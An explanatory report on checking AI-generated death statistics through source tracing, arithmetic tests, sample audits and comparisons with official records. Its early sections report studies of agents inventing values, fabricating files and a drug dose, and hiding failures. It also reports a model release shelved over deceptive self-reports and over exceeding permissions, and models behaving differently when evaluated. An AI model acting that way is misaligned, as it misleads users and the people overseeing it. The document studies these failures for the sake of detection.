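The tool had labelled the request a success in every row except the top one. The high rate for redacted values is worrying because statistical offices routinely withhold small death counts. Some of these replies may be mistakes, since a model that reads an empty field as zero deaths may have misunderstood it. But the model almost never expressed doubt, as only one of 5,111 replies gave a value with a warning.

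The main tests used one model from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and people checked only 30 of the labels. Three other models showed the same pattern, and the smaller ones had higher rates.

In another test, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models tasks with broken tools or missing files (*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*). When asked for a file that did not exist, the agents created and saved a false one in 45% of cases on average, although GPT-5 never did so without indicating that the file was synthetic. The false files included medical records. In another case, an agent logged "Dose found: None" and then gave a specific dose of Xarelto, a blood thinner. The log is good evidence that the agent did not simply make a mistake.

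### How scoring can reward invention

Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more common when a grader scores it highly. If the grader sees only the final report, a convincing false claim can score as well as real work. Smyth and colleagues suggest this as a cause of overclaiming but did not test it. They note that OpenAI blamed similar false claims by an earlier model, o3, on graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts.

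A health department could create the same incentive by training or selecting a system on the number of complete returns. Suppose it awards 1 point for a filled-in return and 0 for a blank. When a hospital has sent nothing, an honest blank scores 0 and an invented count scores 1. If auditors check a share *c* of returns and deduct *P* points for each invention they find, the average score for inventing a return is:

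Average score = (1 − c) − c × P

With checks on 10% of returns and a deduction of 4 points, inventing a figure still earns 0.5 points on average. The department would have to check more than 20% of returns before leaving the figure blank scored better. Awarding 1 point for correctly recording "not received" would require less checking, because an invented figure could then never score higher than an honest entry. But the department should confirm from its transmission log that nothing arrived, or the system could earn full marks by reporting every return as missing.

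The answer format also affects how often systems conceal problems. When Guo and colleagues stopped requiring a fixed format, such as a choice from a list, the share of replies that concealed the problem fell from 87.5–95% to 47.5–72.5% across three models. A form that accepts only a number could similarly increase concealment.

Giving the system an explicit way to report failure worked better. Sethi and colleagues required the model to state whether retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED" before answering, and dishonest replies fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. An operator can add this requirement to the system's instructions without retraining the model.

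### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had scrapped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company did so because the model did not reliably stay within its scope and permissions and fell short in how it told users about the work it had done. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception than in the previous model, including failures to disclose its actions accurately.

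Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had also become less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task was finished, and that OpenAI finds it difficult to balance persistence against staying within limits. A health department faces a similar trade-off, because a system that works harder to complete a table is useful only if it also reports which cells it could not fill. OpenAI plans to look for the root cause and use training that rewards the correct behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

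None of these news reports gives a rate of false statements, so the model cannot be compared with those Smyth and colleagues tested. The reports also concern what the model said about its own actions, not what it said about statistics.

### Is error or deception the larger risk?

This research has mostly studied software tasks and invented records, and it has not found a case of an AI system knowingly misreporting real mortality data. News reports say OpenAI's agents gained unauthorized access to Australia's Medicare insurance system, but they don't describe the agents giving false figures.

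Ordinary error is probably a bigger risk than dishonesty at present. It can affect any request, whereas the invention that Sethi and colleagues measured arises only when data are missing. Suppose a system handles 1,000 requests and gets no usable data for 50 of them. At the average rate they found, about 7 of those 50 replies would be dishonest. In Mathematica's test with survey records, even the best model got 8% of descriptive tasks wrong, and at that rate the other 950 requests would produce 76 mistakes. These rates come from different models and tasks, but dishonest replies would have to be far more common to match the number of mistakes. A department with limited staff would therefore prevent more wrong figures by checking definitions, years and table rows than by looking for lies.

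The reply to this argument is that a few deliberate falsehoods could do more damage than many mistakes, because they would evade checks designed for random error. Suppose 100 districts each report a death count that is typically off by 10. If the errors are random and independent, they partly cancel, and the total is typically off by about 100 (10 × √100). If a system instead makes every count 10 too low, the total is off by 1,000, although no district's error is larger than usual. A system that misreported only where it expected no check could also get a perfect score on an audit.

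Part of this reply holds even if no AI system ever tries to deceive. Sycophancy can push every figure in the direction an official hopes for, and an invented return can look more normal than a real one. Tests may also miss some overclaiming. Smyth and colleagues point out that models may behave differently when they infer that they are being evaluated, so the true rate could be higher than the rate the researchers measured.

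A department can guard against both risks by having separate software log every return the system receives, and by drawing an audit sample the system cannot predict. In the county's case, the log would show 19 returns, and the official would know the claim of 20 was false without deciding whether the system had lied.

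## Tracing a figure and auditing a sample of records

An operator can see from a transmission log that one hospital sent nothing, but not whether the AI system handled the other 19 returns correctly. To find that out, the operator has to check the figures. Opening the source takes minutes, while having qualified people re-judge hundreds of death certificates can take days. It makes sense to start with the quickest checks, because a figure that fails one is already unfit to use.

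### Tracing the figure to its source

Suppose an AI system tells a county official, "The county had 74 overdose deaths in 2025, a rate of 31 per 100,000." The official asks for the source, opens it and looks for the number 74 and six details about it:

| Detail | What the official finds | What the system could have used by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | State health department | A news site's copy of an older table |
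| Series | All drug overdose deaths | Opioid deaths only |
| Place | Deaths that occurred in the county | Deaths of county residents |
| Period | January to December 2025 | The 12 months to June 2025 |
| Vintage | Provisional, published in April 2026 | An earlier provisional release |
| Denominator | None, because the table gives only counts | The population of a different year or area |

Opening the source matters because a chatbot can link to a real page that doesn't contain the figure, as the test of Google Bard showed. If the official can't find 74 in any official table, the number may be an estimate or an invention, and the official shouldn't pass it on as a statistic.

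The count of 74 is genuine, but it includes people from elsewhere who died in the county's hospitals, so it is better suited to planning mortuary space than to planning treatment for residents. The rate of 31 still has no source.

### Testing the arithmetic

In a county of 200,000 residents, 74 deaths is a rate of 37 per 100,000, not the 31 the system reported. A rate of 31 would mean 62 deaths. The system has probably combined a count of deaths that occurred in the county with a rate that covers only its residents. This check works only for crude rates, because an age-adjusted rate can correctly differ from deaths divided by population.

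The official can also add up the parts of a total. If the table gives 50 men and 20 women out of 74 deaths, four deaths are missing, perhaps because the department withholds small counts or some records don't give the person's sex. A sum above the total can mean double counting, but counts by drug can correctly add up to more than the number of deaths, because a death involving both fentanyl and cocaine belongs in the count for each drug.

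Another test compares the figure with earlier periods. WHO's *Site assessment of data quality* (2020), part of a toolkit for checking the data that health facilities report, compares each month with the same month a year earlier and with the average of the previous three months. If the county averaged 6 overdose deaths a month, the monthly count would usually vary between 2 and 11 by chance alone. A report of 15 therefore needs an explanation, such as a dangerous batch of drugs, a backlog of toxicology results or a file that the system read twice.

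These tests need no new data. WHO's *Framework and metrics* (2020) recommends a similar "desk review", which checks whether reports are complete, consistent with each other and in agreement with other sources, and whether the population figures used as denominators are sound. An operator can't assume that someone has already done this, because according to WHO, about 40% of countries showed no clear evidence of quality checks on the facility data they publish.

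Incomplete reports create a further problem, because a system may adjust a total for missing facilities without mentioning it. Countdown to 2030's *How to assess the quality of aggregated routine health facility data* gives a formula for the adjustment:

Adjusted total = reported total + reported total × (1 ÷ c − 1) × k

Here c is the share of reports that arrived, and k is the assumed level of activity at facilities that didn't report compared with those that did. Suppose 12 of 20 similar hospitals report 240 deaths, so c is 0.6. If the other eight had deaths at the same rate, k is 1 and the adjusted total is 400. If they had half the rate, the total is 320, and if they had no deaths, it stays at 240. Countdown to 2030 advises choosing k with experts who know the country's health system. An operator who receives an adjusted total should therefore ask for both c and k.

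A figure can pass every arithmetic test and still be wrong, because a system that invents a death count can easily calculate a matching rate. Passing is therefore only weak evidence of accuracy, although a failed test is strong evidence of an error.

### Recomputing from the records

If the county holds the individual death records, an analyst can select those with the right place, year and cause codes and recount the deaths. The analyst should write the query from the figure's definition, because rerunning the AI system's code would repeat any mistake in it. Testing the query first on a year with a final published total also helps. If the official count for 2023 was 70 and the query finds 58, the analyst knows that something is missing before running the query on 2025.

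Another AI system could write the query, but being able to run code wouldn't guarantee that it used the right method. In the Mathematica test, models that could run code still made mistakes, and Nigenda and colleagues found that accuracy varied more between models on causal questions, such as whether a programme had an effect, than on descriptive ones. They warn that even sophisticated agents can use the wrong statistical method. Someone checking the figure therefore still needs to read the query, even if the agent confidently explains its steps.

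Recomputing shows whether the total follows from the records. It can't show whether the records are right.

### The verification factor

When a figure comes from hospitals' monthly reports, checking it means going back to the registers in which staff first wrote down each event. WHO's method is to send teams to a sample of facilities to count the entries again. The result is a verification factor:

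Verification factor = events recounted in the source documents ÷ events reported

A factor below 1 means that the facility reported too many events, and a factor above 1 means that it reported too few. WHO's reviews mainly cover services and cases, such as vaccinations and confirmed malaria, but the same calculation works for deaths. This invented example has four hospitals:

| Hospital | Deaths reported | Deaths recounted | Verification factor |
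|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 40 | 0.80 |
| B | 50 | 60 | 1.20 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |
| D | 80 | Register missing | None |

Hospitals A, B and C reported 200 deaths in total and the team recounted 200, so the overall factor is 1.00 even though two of the three reports were badly wrong. WHO therefore recommends also giving the share of facilities with factors below 0.90 or above 1.10. The calculation excludes hospital D because WHO includes only facilities that have both their source documents and their monthly reports. This keeps reporting accuracy separate from filing quality, but a hospital that has lost its register may well have the least accurate reports.

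Even hospital C could have errors. If its report left out five deaths and included five people who survived, the totals would still match. A recount also can't reveal a death that nobody entered in the register or a wrong diagnosis that staff copied correctly from the register into the report.

WHO also recommends repeating the check wherever someone adds up reports, such as at a district office. An AI system that adds up hospital returns is another such place. In the earlier case, the system gave 212 deaths as the total from all 20 hospitals, although only 19 had reported. If the 19 real returns add up to 200, the factor is 200 ÷ 212, or 0.94, which is within WHO's 10% margin. That margin is reasonable for people recounting handwritten registers but far too generous for software adding up 19 numbers, where any difference needs an explanation.

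### Correcting a total with an audit sample

A recount works for events that are easy to recognize. Assigning a cause of death takes judgment, so qualified people have to read the certificates again. They rarely have time to read them all, but they can use a random sample to measure the AI system's error and correct its total.

Suppose an AI system labels 1,200 of 10,000 deaths (12%) as overdoses. Experts then judge whether each of 400 randomly chosen deaths was an overdose, without seeing the system's labels. The system had labelled 48 of the 400 as overdoses. The experts agree with 44 of those labels, reject 4 and find 16 overdoses that the system missed.

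The system therefore missed 12 more overdoses than it wrongly included, which is 3% of the sample. Adding this to its share for all the deaths gives the corrected figure:

Corrected share = AI system's share + (missed − wrongly included) ÷ number checked = 12% + (16 − 4) ÷ 400 = 15%

The best estimate is now 1,500 overdose deaths instead of 1,200. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed this approach in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) to combine many machine predictions with a few trusted measurements. They note that the formula for an average or a share is the "difference estimator" long used in survey sampling.

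The uncertainty comes from the 400 checked cases. Each missed overdose counts as +1, each case wrongly labeled an overdose as −1, and each correct label as 0. The average is 0.03. The variance, which measures how widely the values spread, is the average of their squares minus the square of their average, or 20/400 − 0.03² = 0.0491. The margin of a 95% interval is 1.96 × √(0.0491 ÷ 400), or about 2.2 percentage points.

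The experts labeled 60 of the 400 deaths as overdoses, so their labels alone also give an estimate of 15%. But the variance is now 0.15 × 0.85, or 0.1275, and the margin is about 3.5 points.

| Method | Overdose share | 95% interval | Overdose deaths among 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels alone | 12% | None that accounts for the AI's errors | 1,200 |
| Expert labels alone | 15% | 11.5–18.5% | 1,150–1,850 |
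| AI labels corrected with expert labels | 15% | 12.8–17.2% | 1,280–1,720 |

The corrected interval is narrower because the AI system got most of the labels right, so the experts only have to estimate its net error. These intervals are for this set of 10,000 deaths. If the 10,000 were a sample from a larger population, the formula from Angelopoulos and colleagues would widen the corrected interval slightly, to about 12.7–17.3%.

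The sample also gives a verification factor of 60 ÷ 48, or 1.25. This shows that the system reported too few overdoses, but it doesn't show that the system made 20 mistakes, 4 of which offset part of the shortfall.

### How many cases to check

Without the AI labels, the experts would need to judge about 1,000 certificates to get an interval as narrow as the one they got from 400. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb for planning such a sample. The number of human labels needed falls by a fraction of roughly R², the share of the variation in the true answers that the model explains. In the overdose example, R² is about 0.63, close to the actual reduction of about 60%. The rule becomes unreliable with fewer than about 20 checked cases.

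Halving the width of the interval takes roughly four times as many cases, so going from 2.2 points to 1.1 would mean checking about 1,600 certificates. Even if experts check 400 cases and find no mistakes, the true error rate could still be about 0.75%, or 75 mistakes in 10,000 deaths.

Rare causes of death are much harder to audit. In the earlier example, a system reported 590 deaths from a disease that had killed 100 of the 100,000 people who died. A random sample of 400 deaths would probably contain none of the 100. It would be better for the experts to check 200 of the 590 reported deaths. They would find that the disease had caused about 30 of them, which would suggest about 90 among the 590. But they would also need to look for missed cases among the other 99,410 deaths. If they checked 400 of those and found none, they still couldn't rule out that the system had missed more than 700.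 Checking a few hundred records is therefore enough to expose false reports of a rare disease, but not to show that the system found every case.

A poor AI system can make the combined estimate less precise than one based on the experts' labels alone. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) note in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* that the method doesn't automatically improve precision. If the system in the overdose example had picked 12% of deaths at random, the corrected share would still be right on average, but its margin of error would be about 4.7 points, compared with 3.5 for the experts' labels alone.

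A version of the method avoids this by giving the AI labels a weight, λ:

Corrected share = λ × AI system's share + average of (expert label − λ × AI label) in the sample

Each label is 1 for an overdose and 0 for any other death. With a weight of 1, this is the original formula, and with a weight of 0, it uses only the experts' labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the AI system is biased, and that a suitable weight makes it at least as precise as the human labels alone. In the overdose example, the best weight is about 0.87, and using it barely changes the interval.

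### When the correction fails

The method requires a representative sample, but not an accurate AI system. If the experts skip every certificate for which they can't get a toxicology report, and overdoses are more common among those deaths, the corrected share will be too low. A larger sample with the same gap would give a narrower interval around the wrong number. When Song and colleagues tested this kind of problem with data on house prices, every method gave biased results, including the one that used only the checked cases.

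The experts' labels also have to be reliable. If the experts miss one in ten real overdoses, they will find about 54 in the sample instead of 60, and the corrected share will be about 13.5%. The interval won't widen to reflect this error. Having a second expert judge some of the cases independently would show how often the experts disagree, though not which errors they share. In WHO's facility reviews, supervisors similarly return to a small share of the facilities, such as 10%, to verify the teams' results.

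Finally, the correction is reliable only if the AI system and the pattern of deaths have not changed since the sample was taken. An extra 3% that was right for last year's certificates may be wrong after a new drug spreads, doctors change their wording or the developer updates the model. If any of these happens, the county needs a new sample.

Anyone who uses a sample of checked cases to correct a figure needs a new sample if they have already used those cases to improve the system. The system will do unusually well on cases it has learned from, so the correction will look more precise than it is. In a simulation in *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), fitting the model to the same 200 checked cases used for the correction produced "95%" intervals that contained the true value only 87.1% of the time. Cross-fitting, which divides the checked cases into groups and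 predicts each group with a model fitted only to the others, raised this to 94.0%.

### Use on verbal autopsies

Statisticians were correcting verbal-autopsy totals long before language models. *Verbal Autopsy Methods with Multiple Causes of Death* (2008) describes "back calculation", which adjusts a total using the sensitivity and specificity of the method that assigned the causes of death, and traces it to work by Levy and Kass in 1970. Researchers often measured those two rates on hospital deaths, whereas an audit sample comes from the same deaths as the total it corrects.

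Fan, Visokay and colleagues (2024), in *From Narratives to Numbers*, applied prediction-powered inference to the same collection of interviews that Chen and colleagues later used to test GPT-5. They sorted adult deaths into five broad groups, such as communicable diseases and external causes. For each of the six sites, they trained simple text classifiers on the other five and used them to predict the causes of death there. They also asked GPT-4 to predict the causes, without training it on the interviews. They then kept the true causes for 20% of the deaths at each site and used predictions for the rest.

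Fan and colleagues give detailed results for Uttar Pradesh in India, where GPT-4 was right in 75% of cases and the simplest classifier in 60%. They examined how the cause of death varied with age. When they treated the predictions as true, two of the classifiers produced estimates far from the real pattern. After the correction, the estimates matched it whichever model had made the predictions. GPT-4 cost about $3,000 to run and the simple classifiers almost nothing, so a health department with a small budget might do better to spend it on establishing reliable causes of death for a local sample than on a stronger model.

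GPT-4 left 1,503 of 6,763 deaths unclassified. When the researchers read the interviews for those deaths, they found no useful information about the cause, a problem the classifiers had not flagged. The most common text recorded only that the interviewee had thanked the interviewer. No correction can recover the cause of an individual death from such an interview.

This is good evidence that the method can work across places with different mixes of causes, but the test didn't measure death totals. Fan and colleagues also had clinically confirmed causes for every death, which most real projects lack. In a village where people die at home, the experts may be doctors who can only read the same interviews. The doctors in Flaxman and colleagues' example reported 211 stroke deaths when the true number was 266. A correction based on their labels would move an AI system's total towards 211, even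 if the original total was closer to 266.

Chen and colleagues relied on data from other sites for their adjustment. They suggest that a limited amount of local data could also improve language models' totals.

### Asking again, or asking a second model

If an operator has no experts or records to consult, asking the AI system again can expose a doubtful figure but can't confirm one, because both answers come from the same model and usually the same sources.

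Different models often make the same errors, so a second model from another company is less independent than it seems. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two large collections of answers to multiple-choice questions to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Collection | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected if models picked wrong answers at random |
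|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues found no publicly stated connection between the two.

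More recent tests confirm the pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but the correct answer often lost the vote.

Choosing models that write differently reduces shared errors somewhat. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models on ten sets of questions, asking each question five times. They measured how similar two models' writing was by how well a compression program could shrink their texts together. They then scored shared errors from 0, the level expected by chance, to 1, the maximum. The most similar pairs averaged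 0.167 and the least similar 0.086, so even the least similar pairs shared more errors than expected by chance. Choosing models whose answers differed more in meaning made almost no difference.

None of these tests used death statistics, and multiple-choice questions give models only a few ways to be wrong. Two models are unlikely to invent the same death count by chance. If both give 4,217, they probably learned or retrieved it from the same source, which may be the official table or an outdated news story.

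A second model catches fewer errors when it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose two models each get 100 of the same 1,000 figures wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 10 figures, and if a third of those wrong answers matched, comparing the models would miss about 3 errors. Now suppose both are wrong on the same 60 figures and their answers match on 60% of those, the rate in the Helm collection. The comparison would then miss 36 errors. The second model would still expose 64 of the first model's 100 errors, which makes it well worth using, but an operator who expected it to expose 97 would place too much trust in the figures on which the models agree.

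For the same reason, a second model can't replace the experts in an audit. Kim and colleagues found that when one model judged another's answers, it marked errors as correct if it had made the same ones. Suppose a second model checks the 400 overdose certificates and rejects the 4 false labels, but misses 10 of the 16 overdoses that the first model missed. It will find only the other 6, and the corrected share will be 12.5% instead of 15%.

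A second answer is a check on the first only if their errors have different causes. Two chatbots that read the same web page count as one source. A chatbot's answer and an analyst's count from the county's records are much more independent, although both would miss a death that nobody registered.

### Who draws the sample

The company that supplies an AI system, or the team that runs it, has an interest in a good audit result and might choose clear, well-written certificates. Even an honest team may pick the records that are easiest to find, so someone else should draw the sample using random numbers.

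The system also must not know which cases the experts will check. In the overdose example it was wrong on 20 of 400 certificates, or 5%. If it could identify the 400 in advance and took more care with them, or if its operators corrected them by hand, the audit could find no errors while about 480 remained among the other 9,600. The corrected share would stay at 12%, with a misleadingly narrow interval. The following order of work prevents this:

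1. The AI system labels all 10,000 deaths.
2. Someone outside the team that runs it stores a copy of the labels that the team can't change.
3. That person draws 400 deaths at random.
4. Experts judge the 400 certificates without seeing the AI labels, which could influence them.
5. An analyst compares the experts' labels with the stored copy.

Because the labels exist before the draw, neither the system nor the team can adjust them to suit the audit.

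Reviews of health facilities can't always meet this standard. WHO recommends some independence in its periodic assessments, but also close coordination by the health ministry. Its survey teams tell facilities and local authorities about visits beforehand so that staff can help, but this could also give staff time to tidy up their registers. The Global Fund, which finances programmes against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, also uses targeted reviews of 20–40 sites that are generally not statistically representative. Such a review can find serious problems at those sites, but its error rate shouldn't be used to correct a national total.

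## When the official record is late, incomplete or disputed

Experts need access to the individual records to audit a sample, so many operators can only compare an AI system's figure with the official one. A match helps show whether the system copied a table correctly, but it doesn't show how many people died. The official figure may be months behind the deaths or count them by a disputed rule. It may also conflict with another official page, or rest on a study that doesn't exist. In all these cases, the system's figure can be right or wrong whether or not it matches the official one.

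### A count that is still growing

Suppose 1,500 Americans die of drug overdoses in one week. If their records arrive at the pace that Cisewski and colleagues measured for 2023, the official count will be 45 after four weeks, 392 (26.1% of the deaths) after eight and 1,050 after sixteen.

Eight weeks after the deaths, a health official asks two AI systems how many people died. One copies 392 from the official table. The other allows for late records and estimates 1,450. The first answer matches the official count exactly, and the second is nearly four times that count. But the second is about 3% below the true number, while the first misses almost three-quarters of the deaths.

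The simplest way to allow for late records is to divide the count so far by the share of records that normally arrives by then. Here, 392 ÷ 0.261 gives 1,502. The method fails if the pace changes. If laboratories clear a backlog of toxicology tests and 35% of the records arrive within eight weeks, the count will be 525 and the same calculation will give 2,011, a third more, although the number of deaths hasn't changed. An operator who receives an adjusted figure should ask which share the system used and which year it came from.

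Comparing counts of the same age is a safer way to judge a trend. If the count for the same week last year was 480 after eight weeks, this year's eight-week count of 392 suggests that deaths have fallen by 18%. But last year's count has since grown to about 1,840, and comparing 392 with that would suggest a fall of 79%. The official needs last year's eight-week count, which the statistical office may have overwritten, so saving a dated copy of any provisional table is worthwhile.

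### Maternal deaths and the pregnancy checkbox

Late records eventually arrive, but waiting doesn't settle a dispute over what to count. WHO defines a maternal death as one that occurs during pregnancy or within 42 days of its end, from a cause that the pregnancy or its management brought on or made worse. The definition, quoted in *Visualizing the Maternal Health Journey for Learning Health Systems*, excludes accidental and incidental causes. A certifier may not know that a woman who died of heart failure gave birth five weeks earlier. Between 2003 and 2017, US states therefore added a checkbox to death certificates to record whether the woman was pregnant or had recently been.

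The pregnancy checkbox on death certificates helps identify maternal deaths that certifiers would otherwise miss, but ticking it by mistake can cause an unrelated death to be counted as maternal. *Causes contributing to the excess maternal mortality risk* cites studies in which such errors led to overreporting of 21% in four states and 50% in Texas. The errors were most common for women aged 40 and over. MacDorman, Thoma and Declercq (2020), in *Improving US maternal mortality reporting by analyzing literal text on death certificates*, compared the official codes for 2016 and 2017 with the words certifiers had written, and found that most of the maternal deaths had been identified by the checkbox alone.

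NCHS published no official national rate for 11 years because of these problems. When it resumed publication with the 2018 data, it stopped relying on the checkbox for women aged 45 and over. The official rate was 17.4 deaths per 100,000 live births in 2018 and 18.6 in 2023, according to *Progress towards Healthy People 2030 population health goals*.

In 2024, Joseph and colleagues argued in the *American Journal of Obstetrics and Gynecology* that the official rate was still far too high. They counted a death as maternal only if the certifier had mentioned pregnancy among the causes of death:

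| Period | Official method | Written mention required |
|---|---|---|
| 1999–2002 | 9.7 per 100,000 births | 10.2 |
| 2018–2021 | 23.6 | 10.4 |

The rate more than doubled under the official method but hardly changed under the stricter one. CDC disputed the findings, replying that the stricter method is known to produce a substantial undercount because the checkbox identifies real maternal deaths that would otherwise be missed. The article set off a wider debate about how to monitor maternal deaths with imperfect data, and *Perinatal Epidemiology When Data Are Imperfect* (Zeitlin, 2025) introduces three commentaries on it by researchers who have chaired official reviews of such deaths.

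Each side can be right about the other's errors. Suppose 50,000 women under 45 die of disease in a year, 500 of them from maternal causes. Certifiers tick the pregnancy box for all 500 but mention pregnancy in writing for only 350. They also tick the box by mistake for 0.5% of the other 49,500 women, or about 250.

| Counting rule | Real maternal deaths | False ones | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkbox or written mention | 500 | 248 | 748 |
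| Written mention only | 350 | 0 | 350 |

The true number is 500, so one rule's total is 50% too high and the other's is 30% too low. For any rare cause of death, mistakes on one certificate in 200 are enough to produce errors this large.

The evidence suggests that the real US figures are in a similar position. A separate CDC system, the Pregnancy-Related Mortality Surveillance System, includes deaths up to a year after pregnancy, so it should find more deaths. Yet the rates from death certificates are over 50% higher, according to *Pregnancy-Related Deaths in the US, 2018-2022*, which suggests that the official rate is too high. But even if the official rate of 23.6 were cut by 50%, the largest error found, it would be 11.8, still above the critics' 10.4. This is only a rough guide, because the error studies predate the 2018 change. Official figures can also be too low. *Characteristics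 of Maternal Mortality Missed by Vital Statistics in Hong Kong, 2000-2019* concludes that Hong Kong's official figures missed maternal deaths, probably in part because certifiers didn't know about a recent pregnancy.

If an AI system gives the US maternal death rate for 2018–2021 as "about 10", the official table can't show whether the system used a different method of counting or made a mistake. The operator has to ask how the system's source identified maternal deaths. The method matters most for trends, because a system that uses one method for the early figure and another for the late one can produce almost any trend.

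### America.gov

Official pages can also contradict each other. On September 29, 2026, the White House launched America.gov, a website with a chatbot advertised as giving "simple answers only from official government sources". The chatbot runs on Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok. The next day CBS News published *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* by its medical correspondent, Gounder (2026). She asked the chatbot 37 questions on autism, vaccines and other subjects, and it got some right and some wrong.

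When official pages conflict, the chatbot is supposed to prefer the newest one. This rule makes sense for office addresses and application forms, but it failed for a question about the hepatitis B shot for newborns, where Gounder found that the chatbot had missed a court order. CDC's vaccine advisers had voted to weaken the recommendation for this shot, but a federal judge set the vote aside on March 16, more than six months before the launch. The government has appealed only to defend its appointments to the advisory panel, according to Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (2026), and has not challenged the part of the ruling about hepatitis B.

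A court order takes effect whether or not an agency updates its website, so the newest health page can describe a policy that no longer applies. A system that always prefers the newest page would have similar trouble with death statistics. Because offices update provisional tables far more often than final ones, it would choose an incomplete count for last month over a complete one for last year, even when either could answer the question.

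Whether the chatbot would answer also changed within a day. On launch day, a user asked how many children would die because of funding cuts to the US Agency for International Development (USAID), and the chatbot cited a study that estimated 4.5 million additional deaths of children under five by 2030. The next day it replied that it did not provide "estimates of deaths from legislation", according to The New Republic's *Trump Reprograms Government AI Chatbot to Stop Fact-Checking His Lies*.

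No one has confirmed why the chatbot's answers changed. The New Republic's headline attributes the change to reprogramming, but the article says only that this "appears" to have happened. The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that it was unclear whether the administration had changed the settings. The White House said only that it would keep updating the site to provide accurate information.

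The refusals don't fit a single overnight change. Legum (2026), in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, reports that the chatbot answered a question about grocery prices on Tuesday morning, refused it that afternoon and was answering similar questions again by the evening. On Wednesday it refused one reporter's question about whether inflation had been the worst in history but answered another's. Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, found that colleagues in different places got different answers to the same question that morning, and that by the time her article appeared the chatbot was again answering some of the questions it had refused.

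Experts whom Lotz consulted gave several possible explanations. Someone may have changed the hidden instructions that the models receive with every question. But chance could also determine whether a borderline question is classed as political, Gemini and Grok may treat such a question differently, and the site can reuse a stored answer for up to two hours. Lotz asked the General Services Administration about the chatbot's restrictions, but the agency did not immediately respond.

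For a relief worker, the cause matters less than the fact that a figure can disappear. Neither the earlier answer nor the later refusal is evidence of whether the estimate was right. The 4.5 million is a projection of deaths that mostly haven't happened yet, so no official count can confirm it. The relief worker needs the study itself, including its assumptions about which programmes would close and who would replace them. Saving the first answer with its date and source would have been enough to find the study again.

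### Studies that do not exist

An official document can also contain figures that have no real source. In May 2025 a commission led by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, published a report on children's health, "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA), that cited more than 500 studies. The news organization NOTUS reported a week later that seven of them did not exist. Tuquero (2025), in *How fake citations appeared in RFK Jr.'s MAHA report*, counts four non-existent papers and three real ones whose findings the MAHA report misdescribed.

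One of the non-existent papers was supposedly by the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, who told NOTUS that she had not written it. The reference looked normal. It included a reputable journal, a volume and issue number, and a digital object identifier (DOI), a permanent link to an article. Tuquero describes three checks that exposed it: a search for the title found nothing, the DOI led to an error page, and the journal issue had a different article where this one should have been.

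The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, blamed "formatting issues" and said they did not negate the substance of the report. *'Make America Healthy Again' Report Cites Nonexistent Studies* (Kennard and Manto, 2025) reports that she declined to comment on whether the commission had used AI. HHS called the problems "minor citation and formatting errors", according to Michigan Public's *White House acknowledges problems in RFK Jr.'s 'Make America Healthy Again' report* (2025). Some web addresses in the references contained "oaicite", a string that users have found in ChatGPT's output. This is good evidence that someone used ChatGPT for part of the work, but not that ChatGPT wrote the report.

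The government replaced all seven references on the day of the NOTUS story. Five of the replacements were completely different, and two were real studies by the researchers named in the false references. An unnamed administration source told NOTUS that "nothing changes in the report". In fact, some of the figures changed:

| Subject | First version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| Adolescents with anxiety symptoms | 20–25% | New source gives 21% |
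| Adolescents with depressive symptoms | 15–20% | New source gives 17% |
| Overprescribing in mild asthma | 25–40% of cases | Figure removed |

The first two figures were about right, although their source was invented. The asthma figure had no support, and the doctor listed first on the supposed study told NOTUS that the figure overgeneralized his research. A reader of the first version could not have told these cases apart without trying to open the references.

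An AI system that learned from the first version of the federal report, or found an old copy of it, could tell a clinician that 25–40% of mild asthma cases are overprescribed and accurately cite the report. The clinician would find that figure there, but checking the study the report cites would reveal the problem.

Invented references are also becoming more common in medical journals. Maxim Topaz and colleagues at Columbia University published an audit in *The Lancet* in May 2026 that covered almost 2.5 million papers. Their software looked up each reference's identifier and compared the title there with the one that the paper gave. It then searched four databases for any reference that didn't match, and classified as fabricated those that appeared in none of them. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) gives these results:

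| Period | Papers with at least one fabricated reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

The often-repeated "12-fold" increase refers instead to the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers, which rose from about 4 in 2023 to 51.3 at the end of 2025. A single paper can contain several. Review articles had a rate 57% higher than other papers, which is worrying because clinicians and chatbots both use reviews as summaries of the evidence.

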